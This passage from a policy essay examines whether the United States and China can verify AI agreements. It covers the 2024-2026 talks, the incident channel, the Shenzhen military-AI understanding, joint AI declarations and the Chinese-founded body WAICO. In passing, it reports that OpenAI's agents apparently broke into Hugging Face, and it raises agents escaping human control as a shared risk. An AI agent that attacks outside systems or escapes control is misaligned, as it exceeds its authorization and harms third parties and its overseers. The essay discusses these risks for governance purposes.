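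The United States and the Soviet Union did not need threats to cooperate against smallpox, because each wanted the disease gone regardless of what the other did. China, by contrast, gained little from ending the theft covered by its hacking agreement with the United States except relief from American pressure, so its reason to comply depended on Washington's willingness to keep up that pressure.

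### What can four cases show?

These cases show that selfish rivals sometimes keep useful agreements. They can't show how often such agreements succeed, because they are famous examples and not a random sample. Adversaries seldom agree to limit their weapons, according to *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), New Books Network's summary of a new book by Jane Vaynman. If governments mostly sign agreements they can monitor, the treaties that exist will make cooperation look easier than it is.

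The cases also can't show whether generous governments keep their promises better than selfish ones, since every government in them had selfish motives. Only the hacking agreement involved China, and its result was the most ambiguous. There may be other, undiscovered violations. The biological weapons ban might look much more successful today if defectors hadn't exposed violations of it.

### How AI differs

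Almost every person infected with smallpox developed a visible rash, so health workers could search for remaining cases and eventually establish that there were none. AI safety has no comparable endpoint. A year without a disaster might mean that governments kept their promises, or just that they were lucky.

Nuclear inspectors could count missiles and watch workers destroy them. An AI model is a file that someone can copy in secret, so deleting it in front of an inspector proves little. Large data centres are easier to find, but satellite photographs don't show which models are running inside. To find out, inspectors would need access to the computers or to records of their use, which could expose other secrets.

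A government might refuse such access even if it were complying. Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Iraq did this because it thought the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, rather than because it had weapons to hide.

Biological weapons are probably the closest parallel to AI models that companies use only internally. The same laboratory can develop a vaccine or a weapon, just as the same model can help a drug company or a terrorist. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian benefits. The Soviet case suggests that insiders may be the best source of evidence when outsiders can't see what a facility is doing. But a Chinese engineer who reported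 a secret AI project to foreigners would run a serious risk.

AI attacks would leave traces on victims' computers, as Chinese hacking did before 2015, but the culprit could be harder to identify. FireEye's clues included the language settings in malicious software and the hours at which hackers worked, and an AI agent can work at any hour in any language. Even if investigators traced the agent to a Chinese company, they would still have to find out whether the government had ordered the attack, a criminal had paid to use the agent, or the agent had escaped human control.

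Some AI promises are much easier to check. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test whether it helps with a dangerous pathogen. If both governments allowed it, researchers could also place harmless test orders with Chinese and Western DNA synthesis companies to see whether their screening works. Neither check would require access to a secret laboratory or data centre.

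## What have AI talks with Beijing produced so far?

Since May 2024, Washington and Beijing have held at least two rounds of official AI talks, declared that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI accidents. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, their presidents have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Few of these promises are easy to check, and none of them limits the AI systems that either country may build. The incident channel is probably the most useful step, but it is unclear whether it works.

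| Step | What the two sides promised | What they wrote down | What outsiders can check | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | To exchange views on AI risks | Separate summaries | That the meeting took place | No second round under President Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | To keep nuclear decisions under human control | Matching sentences in separate statements | Almost nothing | No public rules on what human control requires |
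| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Separate statements, with different names for AI | Whether officials meet, if they announce it | A second round planned for late November, outcome unconfirmed |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | To keep humans involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Nothing on this point | Almost nothing | No explanation of how it would work |

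### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, and the foreign ministry led China's. American officials had said beforehand that their technology policies were not up for negotiation, which ruled out any relief from chip controls.

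After the Geneva meeting, Washington said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and argued that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. Both had already made these complaints in public, and they held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025. Neither government had promised anything in Geneva beyond an exchange of views, so the meeting is poor evidence of whether Beijing keeps its word.

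The nuclear statement was more specific. After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments published matching sentences promising to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to follow. Washington therefore got a commitment it had sought from Beijing by repeating its own.

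Outsiders can't check whether the American and Chinese militaries are honoring the promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both have strong reasons of their own to do so. If both already intended to keep a human in charge, the agreement made them little safer. It could have done more if officials had gone on to discuss which warning systems may use AI, or how much time a human needs to decide. The obvious forum for that was the nuclear arms control talks, but Beijing had suspended them in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

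### The September agreement

The talks restarted in September 2026 with different officials and in a new forum, the two countries' trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under those consultations, according to National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The same round also covered tariffs and investment. Both men have direct access to their leaders and meet often, which should help the AI talks, but a trade dispute could now easily delay them.

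Bessent hoped for more than a hotline. Now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he wanted to start discussing agreements on the main AI risks, including non-state actors and agents that escape control. He said that OpenAI's managers, not its agents, were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and that AI labs could slow down whenever they liked.

The summit between Trump and Xi later that week produced less. It ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), and each government instead published its own list of outcomes. The White House's list, released late on 25 September, included a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

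The Chinese foreign ministry listed the same two outcomes, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The main difference was what each side called the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI", which is Trump's preferred term. The Chinese ministry wrote of a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence", which stops short of adopting the term.

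The disagreement over the name matters little as long as both governments apply their texts to the same systems. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could claim that the system involved wasn't superintelligent. Trump's officials use the word for all AI, so they presumably don't intend the narrower meaning. The lack of a joint text is a bigger problem, because the two governments will have no common wording to consult if they later disagree about what they promised.

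### What counts as an incident?

The two governments have not said publicly what would trigger a warning. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would handle communications on each side. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

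Some people on the Chinese side seem to want precise rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account, wrote in early October that people involved in the Chinese negotiations had blamed the lack of detail on too little time. Its article, which 华尔街见闻 republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed that the November talks define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. It also proposed that the two sides agree on which incidents they must report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen if one of them fails to report.

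A government that wanted only a ceremony would have little reason to suggest penalties for silence, though a state-media article isn't a negotiating position and Beijing gives up nothing by publishing one. If Chinese officials repeat these demands in private, they will have moved closer to the kind of sacrifices that distinguish a wish for safety from a wish for prestige.

A channel also depends on what governments know. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. If the victim had been a Chinese company, even a sincere American government might have had nothing to report for a week. The channel would work much better if each country required its AI companies to report accidents quickly to their own government.

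Early warnings matter because an accident can look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thinks it is unclear how the government responsible would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. A call would help, but a government that was attacking deliberately would also claim it was an accident. Technical evidence, such as records of the agents' instructions, would make the explanation more believable, and the governments would need to decide in advance how much of it they would share.

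The two countries' military hotline is a discouraging precedent. Beijing suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then made little use of it. If Beijing treats the AI channel the same way, it could be unavailable in a crisis, when officials would most need it. Military officials from both countries met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

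### Bessent's aims for the dialogue

Bessent described the dialogue's purpose most fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should protect both countries from shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, and let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected officials to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

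The part about testing is potentially the most valuable, because a hotline does not prevent accidents. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes this objection to the incident channel in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, and he sees an obstacle in American policy.

Trump's remarks support Abiri's concern. At the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent's plan avoids that problem by asking for very little, since governments can exchange best practices without changing what they do. Outsiders could later look for results, such as Chinese regulators requiring a test that American laboratories already used, but they would struggle to show that the dialogue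 was the cause.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Their understanding on military AI is missing from the written statements, so most of what the public knows about it comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day.

Bessent worded the understanding in at least three ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. These would be very different rules. Suppose a general approves an attack and then sends out drones that choose their own targets. The attack would satisfy the last version because a human was involved in launching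 it, but it would break the first unless a human also approved each target.

Other accounts of the meeting are vaguer. Xinhua, which Rediff (2026) quotes alongside Bessent, reported that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xi didn't mention weapons in that passage. Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards were a good thing. When they asked what this meant, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

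The understanding would be hard to verify even with a precise text, because investigators usually can't tell from a missile's remains whether a person or a program chose the target. The governments could at least agree on a list of decisions that humans must make. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that analysts still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, and he wants them to develop some before a disaster. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

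### Did the November talks take place?

*中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two sides had set 27 November for the next round and that officials had already held several preparatory discussions on the agenda and participants. No second source confirms the date, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place or who attended. The two governments have also agreed to create the incident channel, but there is no public confirmation that anyone has staffed, tested or used it.

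Relations between the US and China were strained at the time. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

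China's commerce ministry complained on 1 December about these restrictions and about Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups. United Daily News's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批* reports that the ministry said American measures departed from what the two leaders had agreed. In the newspaper's account of the statement, the ministry did not threaten to suspend the AI talks. If the talks survive this dispute, that will be modest evidence that Beijing values them for more than the relief from controls it hoped to gain.

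### What did each side get?

Supporters of the talks can argue that selfish rivals keep arrangements like these. If China mistook an escaped American AI agent for an attack and retaliated, both countries would suffer, so each has its own reason to send and receive warnings. A hotline is cheap and doesn't require either government to trust the other's values. More ambitious agreements are not available. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

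The talks also haven't noticeably softened Washington's stance on China, as the new chip rule shows. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Critics can reply that Beijing has already received its main benefit from the talks, which is recognition from the United States. When Bessent speaks of two countries with "the responsibilities of leadership", he describes China much as Xi does, as a responsible major power. Berkowitz reads the September agreement as an American acknowledgement that China is a serious competitor in AI. China's own obligations, however, are still undefined. The Shenzhen understanding is worse in this respect, because Beijing can take credit for restraint and then deny that it promised anything if one of its autonomous weapons later kills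 people.

The critics are right that nobody can verify most of these commitments, but they probably exaggerate what the United States gave up for them. American presidents would meet Xi about trade even if they never mentioned AI, so the AI talks add only a little to his standing. The published outcomes do not endorse cyber sovereignty or censorship. Bessent, not Beijing, announced the military understanding and listed it among the main achievements of Trump's trip. If the promise turns out to be empty, the American desire to claim a success will be partly to blame for any prestige China gained from it.

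American interest in the talks may not last either. Chan thinks Trump feels free to approve them because he is confident the United States is ahead. If so, Washington could lose interest as Chinese models catch up, even though both countries would then have more dangerous systems to warn each other about. This is a good reason to settle the details of the incident channel soon.

The two governments could begin by calling each other. Operators of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 exchanged test messages around the clock, so each side knew the other was there. American and Chinese officials could do the same without revealing anything about their AI models, then rehearse a made-up accident to see whether they agree on what to report.

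## Do joint AI declarations legitimize authoritarian government?

Critics worry more about AI texts that dozens of governments endorse at once than about joint US-China statements, because the multilateral texts place China's name beside those of democracies under a list of shared values. Since 2023 China has endorsed at least five such texts: the Bletchley Declaration, two UN General Assembly resolutions, and declarations from summits in Paris and New Delhi. None of them is binding, unlike the UN cybercrime convention, which is a treaty.

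Beijing has gained favourable publicity from these texts and, in one case, a phrase that it used against the United States on the day the text was adopted. There is little sign that the texts have stopped anyone from criticising China, or that critics have used the promises China made in them.

### Four possible harms

A joint declaration could do harm by raising Beijing's standing abroad. Showing this would require evidence, beyond flattering newspaper articles, that foreign officials or voters trusted Beijing more afterwards or did something for it that they had previously refused to do. For instance, a city that had rejected Chinese surveillance cameras might buy them and cite the declaration as reassurance.

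The Communist Party could also use a declaration as propaganda at home, by telling Chinese citizens that the world admires how their government manages AI. Chinese-language news coverage would be good evidence of whether it does this. A survey experiment could test whether the propaganda works, by comparing approval of the government between people who read about the declaration and people who didn't.

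A contested phrase in a joint declaration can do harm long after the summit, because diplomats like to reuse "agreed language", which governments have already accepted and nobody has to negotiate again. To establish that a phrase did such harm, someone would have to trace it into a later resolution, law or dispute and show that it made a difference there.

Finally, governments that sign a declaration with China may become reluctant to criticise the Chinese government. If so, they should criticise it less often or more mildly than similar governments that did not sign. This is hard to measure because almost every large country signs most of these declarations.

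### The argument over inviting China to Bletchley

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, despite objections from within the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

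The declaration itself contains little that should have worried Truss. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) welcomes efforts to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms" and recognises that privacy, fairness and accountability need attention. It does not mention sovereignty, but it does accept that countries might classify AI risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Beijing could cite those words to defend its censorship rules, but an American government that wants hardly any AI rules could cite them just as easily.

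China also accepted a fairly strong statement about the dangers of AI. The governments at Bletchley agreed that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control as concerns. That was almost three years before Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a danger specific to AI.

However, Truss objected to the invitation, and better wording in the declaration wouldn't address that. Anyone who thinks attendance is itself an honour will count that against the summit, whatever the governments there agreed. The UK government lists 28 countries and the European Union as represented, and New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. In a group that large, attending was a much smaller honour for China than a state visit would have been.

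### Two UN resolutions with the same sponsors

In 2024 China and the United States each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and each co-sponsored the other's. A co-sponsor puts its name to a draft before the Assembly adopts it, which is a stronger endorsement than not objecting.

The American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), came first. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. Its sponsor list begins with 55 governments, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan. China and India are among those that joined later, and Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reports that China joined at the last minute. Russia is not on the list.

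China's UN General Assembly resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on 1 July. Its original 28 sponsors included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela. The United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Ukraine and Russia then added their names, but India did not.

Ukraine and Russia therefore sponsored the same text during the third year of a full-scale war between them, which is not good evidence that either had become more willing to accept the other's government. India was not among the sponsors. Because the Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, a government that disliked China's text could decline to sponsor it without having to oppose help for poor countries.

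The two resolutions differ most on human rights. In the American-led text, which China co-sponsored, the UN General Assembly called on all member states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that can't be operated in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. It also affirmed that the rights people have offline apply online, and warned of unlawful interference with privacy.

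The Chinese-led resolution also has human rights language, but it is more general. In it, the UN General Assembly recalled the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and stated that human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected". The text lacks the American resolution's call to stop using certain systems, and it doesn't mention privacy. Both resolutions define trustworthy AI with a list of adjectives, and only the American list includes "privacy preserving". However, governments reaffirmed the American resolution in the preamble of the Chinese-led one, so China has endorsed the stronger wording twice.

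The Chinese resolution does not contain the word "sovereignty", although Basu describes it as linking AI with national sovereignty. Its closest wording is a repeated reference to developing countries' "national needs, policies and priorities", and the earlier American resolution uses almost the same phrase. If such wording helps authoritarian governments, then the American resolution helps them too.

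The most useful phrase for Beijing in the Chinese-led text was the Assembly's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Ten days before the text was adopted, the US Treasury proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that on the day of adoption China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that the American measures did not foster an inclusive business environment and called on Washington to lift them.

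This is the clearest case of a contested phrase becoming agreed language and then being used against a country that had agreed to it. The effect was small, since the Treasury still issued its final investment rule in October 2024 and Fu would have attacked the rule without the resolution. But American diplomats had endorsed words that Beijing could quote back at the United States. They might have prevented this with careful drafting, for example by asking for an exception for national security measures.

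### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris AI Action Summit ended on 11 February 2025 with a statement that China signed and the United States and Britain did not. According to Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), the signatories endorsed an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" that would make AI "human rights-based". "Multi-stakeholder" means that companies, researchers and campaign groups help make decisions alongside governments. Beijing resists this principle elsewhere. The Jamestown Foundation finds that China's own framework for global AI governance emphasises cooperation between states and pays little attention to non-governmental actors.

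Neither the United States nor Britain cited China's presence as its reason for not signing. The United States did not immediately explain its decision, according to Reuters, and a spokesperson for the British prime minister said that Britain would sign only initiatives in its national interest. Britain also complained that the statement lacked practical clarity and did not deal adequately with national security. All the EU member states' delegations, however, voted to endorse the statement, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

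A year later, the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the New Delhi Declaration alongside China and Russia, according to ThePrint (2026). The number of endorsements depends on the date. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91.

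The New Delhi declaration's language suits Beijing better than that of earlier summit declarations. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) notes that governments stressed multi-stakeholder engagement but also respect for national sovereignty. Tech Policy Press' *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* argues that governments neglected human rights in New Delhi and should use a later meeting in Geneva to reaffirm them.

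| Text | Human rights | National choice | Safety | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Protect rights and freedoms, including privacy | Risk categories may reflect "national circumstances" | Possible catastrophic misuse and problems of control | China, US, UK |
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Rules in line with "national priorities and circumstances" | Testing before use, and reporting of incidents | China, US, UK |
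| China-led resolution, July 2024 | General respect for rights, without privacy | Aid in line with "national needs, policies and priorities" | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with few details | China, US, UK |
| Paris, 2025 | "Human rights-based" AI | "International frameworks for all" | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | China, but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Left behind, according to Tech Policy Press | Respect for national sovereignty | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, without concrete commitments | China, US, UK |

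The table shows detailed language on safety and rights giving way to sovereignty, but this is not simply a Chinese victory, because India and the United States also promoted sovereignty. India, a democracy and a rival of China, hosted the New Delhi summit, and NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reports that the Indian government highlighted the emphasis on sovereignty. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that American officials promoted American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" capabilities. It also describes a general shift at the summit from safety to spreading and using AI, which Washington also preferred.

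"National sovereignty" therefore had at least three meanings in New Delhi: depending less on foreign suppliers, buying American equipment and running it domestically, or censoring citizens without complaints from abroad. Chinese diplomats can cite the declaration in support of the third. But blaming China for the wording would require evidence that Chinese negotiators asked for it, or that India would have left it out if China had not attended.

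### Publicity for Beijing

Chinese state media use these texts to praise the government. After the American-led resolution, Global Times' *Cooperation among major countries important to AI devt* (2024) cited analysts who saw China's co-sponsorship as proof of its responsible attitude and commitment to "true multilateralism". When the Assembly adopted China's own resolution, Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) credited China with a "pivotal role". After the Paris summit, Gong's *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (2025), published in a Chinese science newspaper, pointed out that China had signed the statement while the United States and Britain had refused.

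All three articles are in English, so they are aimed mainly at foreigners. They show that Beijing tries to improve its image abroad, but not that it persuaded anybody. They are also poor evidence of propaganda at home, because they don't show what Chinese readers were told or whether it changed their minds. And because the Chinese government controls its newspapers, it can get flattering articles published without a foreign government's signature.

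A little evidence comes from outside China. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, said the adoption of the two resolutions by consensus showed "widespread global support" for American and Chinese leadership on AI. An independent news agency thus placed Beijing beside Washington as a leader in making AI safer. Bloomberg, however, called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic".

Gong's article also points to a weakness in the case for refusing to sign. The article's contrast works only because the United States and Britain stayed out. If both had signed in Paris, China would have been one of about sixty countries endorsing a vague text, and its signature would have been much less newsworthy.

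### Did the co-signers go quiet?

The United States clearly does not treat joint AI declarations as legitimizing authoritarian government. Two months after China joined the American resolution, US officials in Geneva raised China's misuse of AI, and the United States has tightened its controls on Chinese technology several times since. In March 2024, less than five months after the Bletchley Declaration, Britain blamed Chinese state-affiliated hackers for an attack on its Electoral Commission and imposed sanctions.

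In October 2024, Australia read a statement to the UN General Assembly's human rights committee on behalf of 15 countries, criticising China's treatment of people in Xinjiang and Tibet. All of them except Lithuania had co-sponsored China's AI resolution less than four months earlier, according to the UN's lists of sponsors.

The comparison with the previous year is less reassuring, because in October 2023 Britain delivered a similar statement about Xinjiang for 51 countries, 36 more than a year later. Either fewer governments were willing to criticise China publicly in 2024, or fewer were asked to. The AI resolution is an unlikely cause, because the governments most active in criticising China also sponsored it. Trade, loans, a different organiser and the addition of Tibet are more plausible explanations. But the fall shows that governments' willingness to speak out can change quickly, and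 we can't rule out that friendly cooperation on many small subjects, including AI, contributes to such changes.

Officials are also most likely to stay silent where their silence is hardest to detect. An official may leave a paragraph about censorship out of a speech because a summit is coming up, and nobody outside the ministry will know. Researchers would have to interview officials or compare drafts to find such cases.

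### Research on autocrats and international bodies

Political scientists have studied the related question of whether international organisations help authoritarian governments stay in power. In *Clubs of Autocrats* (2021), Maria Debre used survival analysis to examine how membership of regional organisations related to the survival of authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010. This statistical method estimates how the risk of an event, here the fall of a regime, varies with other conditions.

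Debre found that regimes were more likely to survive if they belonged to regional organisations with more authoritarian members. Membership seemed to protect them against popular threats such as civil unrest, but not against military coups. She attributes this to support from fellow autocrats, who supply money and arguments that a ruler can use at home and shield him from outside interference in a crisis, so legitimacy is only part of her explanation. Secure autocrats may also simply be more willing to form such organisations, and a statistical model can't completely rule this out.

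Little of this applies to a non-binding AI declaration. A regional organisation can send money, troops or friendly election observers year after year, whereas a declaration provides only a joint statement and some publicity. The effect Debre found also depends on who the other members are, and most governments at Bletchley were democracies. China's government was in no danger of falling in 2023, so any effect of the summit on its survival would be almost impossible to detect.

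Her findings fit WAICO better, because it is a permanent organisation with many authoritarian members and will distribute training and technology. The fit is still imperfect, since WAICO has members on several continents and deals only with civilian AI. Small, insecure governments that receive Chinese equipment and support may have more to gain from it politically than China's government does.

Research on human rights treaties is perhaps more relevant, because it deals with promises that a government may not intend to keep. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), a study of government repression from 1976 to 1999 by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, found that governments often ratified these treaties for show, and that repression sometimes got worse afterwards. But it also found that pressure from international campaign groups, which could invoke the same human rights norms,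 improved governments' behaviour.

Beth Simmons reached a partly similar conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She found that treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because people there had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success. China is a stable autocracy that imprisons many of its human rights lawyers. This evidence suggests that even a binding promise would change little inside China, and a declaration would change less.

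### ARTICLE 19's objection

The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes a fuller case than most critics against lending China legitimacy. Its head of China work, Michael Caster, told CEIAS in August 2026 that cyber sovereignty is a model of digital government "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law". He argues that when China asks others to respect each state's choice of AI technology, it is asking them to defer to state control of information and accept authoritarian technology as a legitimate alternative to rights-based systems.

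Caster thinks China favours the parts of the UN system where governments decide alone. For instance, it prefers the intergovernmental elements of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, to the Internet Governance Forum, where campaign groups and engineers also take part. In the week of WAICO's launch, China also presented a position paper to a UN body on cybersecurity that again promoted cyber sovereignty. If he is right, the damage would come from many declarations together, none of which would look alarming alone.

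He was particularly troubled that Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, was among WAICO's 29 first signatories. He called this "lending early legitimacy" to an organisation built to make Beijing's alternative seem normal. But he described China's bid for leadership as still "more aspirational than impactful".

Caster was writing about WAICO, and his argument is much stronger against it than against Bletchley or Paris. Joining an organisation whose founder rejects independent scrutiny is different from getting that founder to sign a text that includes human rights. His point about accumulation does apply to declarations, and New Delhi is some evidence for it. But it should be compared with what would have happened if China had stayed out of all five texts. China would have promised nothing about human rights or privacy in AI, and it would still have founded WAICO.

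He also quotes Xi's phrase "true multilateralism," which he says China increasingly uses to justify building parallel institutions. The Global Times used the same phrase to praise China for supporting an American resolution. Beijing can apparently apply it to almost anything, so its presence in a text is less useful for predicting the text's effects.

### Has anyone held Beijing to its signature?

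Supporters of joint texts reply that a signature also gives critics a standard to hold China to. China has now endorsed a call to stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law, so critics can ask why it hasn't stopped. In *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an Inter Press Service interview with Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the campaign network CIVICUS describes China as using AI on a large scale to censor, control and monitor its people. The interview appeared two years after Beijing co-sponsored the American resolution.

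There seems to be no prominent example of a government or campaign group using China's endorsement of any of the five texts in this way. Caster doesn't do so in his comments on WAICO. The best-documented attempt to hold a co-sponsor to one of the texts was made on Beijing's behalf, when Fu Cong complained about American investment rules.

The Helsinki Final Act shows that a declaration signed with an authoritarian government can help dissidents. The Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other countries signed the non-binding agreement in August 1975. Moscow wanted the West to accept the borders drawn in Europe after 1945, and many Western critics thought it had got this in exchange for empty promises on human rights. But in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents formed the Moscow Helsinki Group to document their government's violations of those promises. The authorities imprisoned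 Orlov and several others, and the group disbanded in 1982. By then similar groups had appeared elsewhere, and Western governments raised their cases at follow-up conferences for years.

This would be harder to do in China today, where dissidents would struggle to organise openly and the work would fall mostly on exiles and foreign groups. The AI texts are also vaguer than the Helsinki Act, and governments have not set up regular meetings to review compliance. Critics of China's human rights record already have better tools, such as the UN treaty against racial discrimination, which China has ratified. In August 2018, the committee that monitors the treaty questioned Chinese officials about the mass detention of Uyghurs. The officials denied it, but within months Beijing publicly acknowledged the camps and called them vocational training centres.

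That committee could demand an answer because the treaty entitles it to examine China's record periodically. Governments could include a smaller version of this review in the next AI declaration by promising to report after a year on which systems they had tested against human rights law and which they had stopped using. Beijing or Washington might refuse to sign. In the meantime, any co-sponsor of the March 2024 resolution could easily put the same question to China in public.

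## Does joining a Chinese-founded body give China control of the agenda?

Unlike a declaration, an organisation meets every year, hires staff and keeps choosing new things to work on. A country that joins WAICO could spend decades discussing questions that Beijing picked, using drafts that Beijing wrote. But the treaty gives China little formal power to control the agenda. If all 38 signatories ratify, China will have one vote, the same as Dominica, and will need a dozen allies to block a decision. China's advantages are the secretariat in Shanghai, its money, and a rule that lets WAICO start work with only three members.

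### How hosts and founders get their way

Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because everyone else has limited time to contest it. Suppose an office in Shanghai circulates a forty-paragraph draft on AI agents, and a small country sends two diplomats to discuss it. They might contest five paragraphs. The other thirty-five will probably stay in, including some the diplomats would have disliked if they had understood them.

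An organisation's staff usually draft its agenda, summarise what members said at the last meeting and suggest which experts to consult, so governments compete for senior posts. Taiwan attended the International Civil Aviation Organization's 2013 assembly as a guest but was not invited in 2016, when a Chinese official was the organisation's secretary-general. Beijing might have kept Taiwan out anyway, since it was putting pressure on Taiwan's new government elsewhere too, but a friendly secretariat probably helped.

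A host country also decides who can enter to attend meetings. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. Few organisations would move a meeting because the host had refused a visa to a critical academic or a campaigner from Hong Kong.

Money affects the agenda because staff work on whatever has a budget. The World Health Organization gets most of its income from voluntary contributions, and donors reserve much of that money for purposes they choose. A disease that interests a rich donor can therefore get more attention, without a vote, than one that most member states consider urgent.

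Finally, a host can keep a subject off the agenda. Members can vote against a bad proposal, but it is harder for them to get a question discussed when nobody has prepared it. For example, WAICO could hold ten meetings on AI in farming and none on testing advanced models, without members ever voting on whether to leave safety out.

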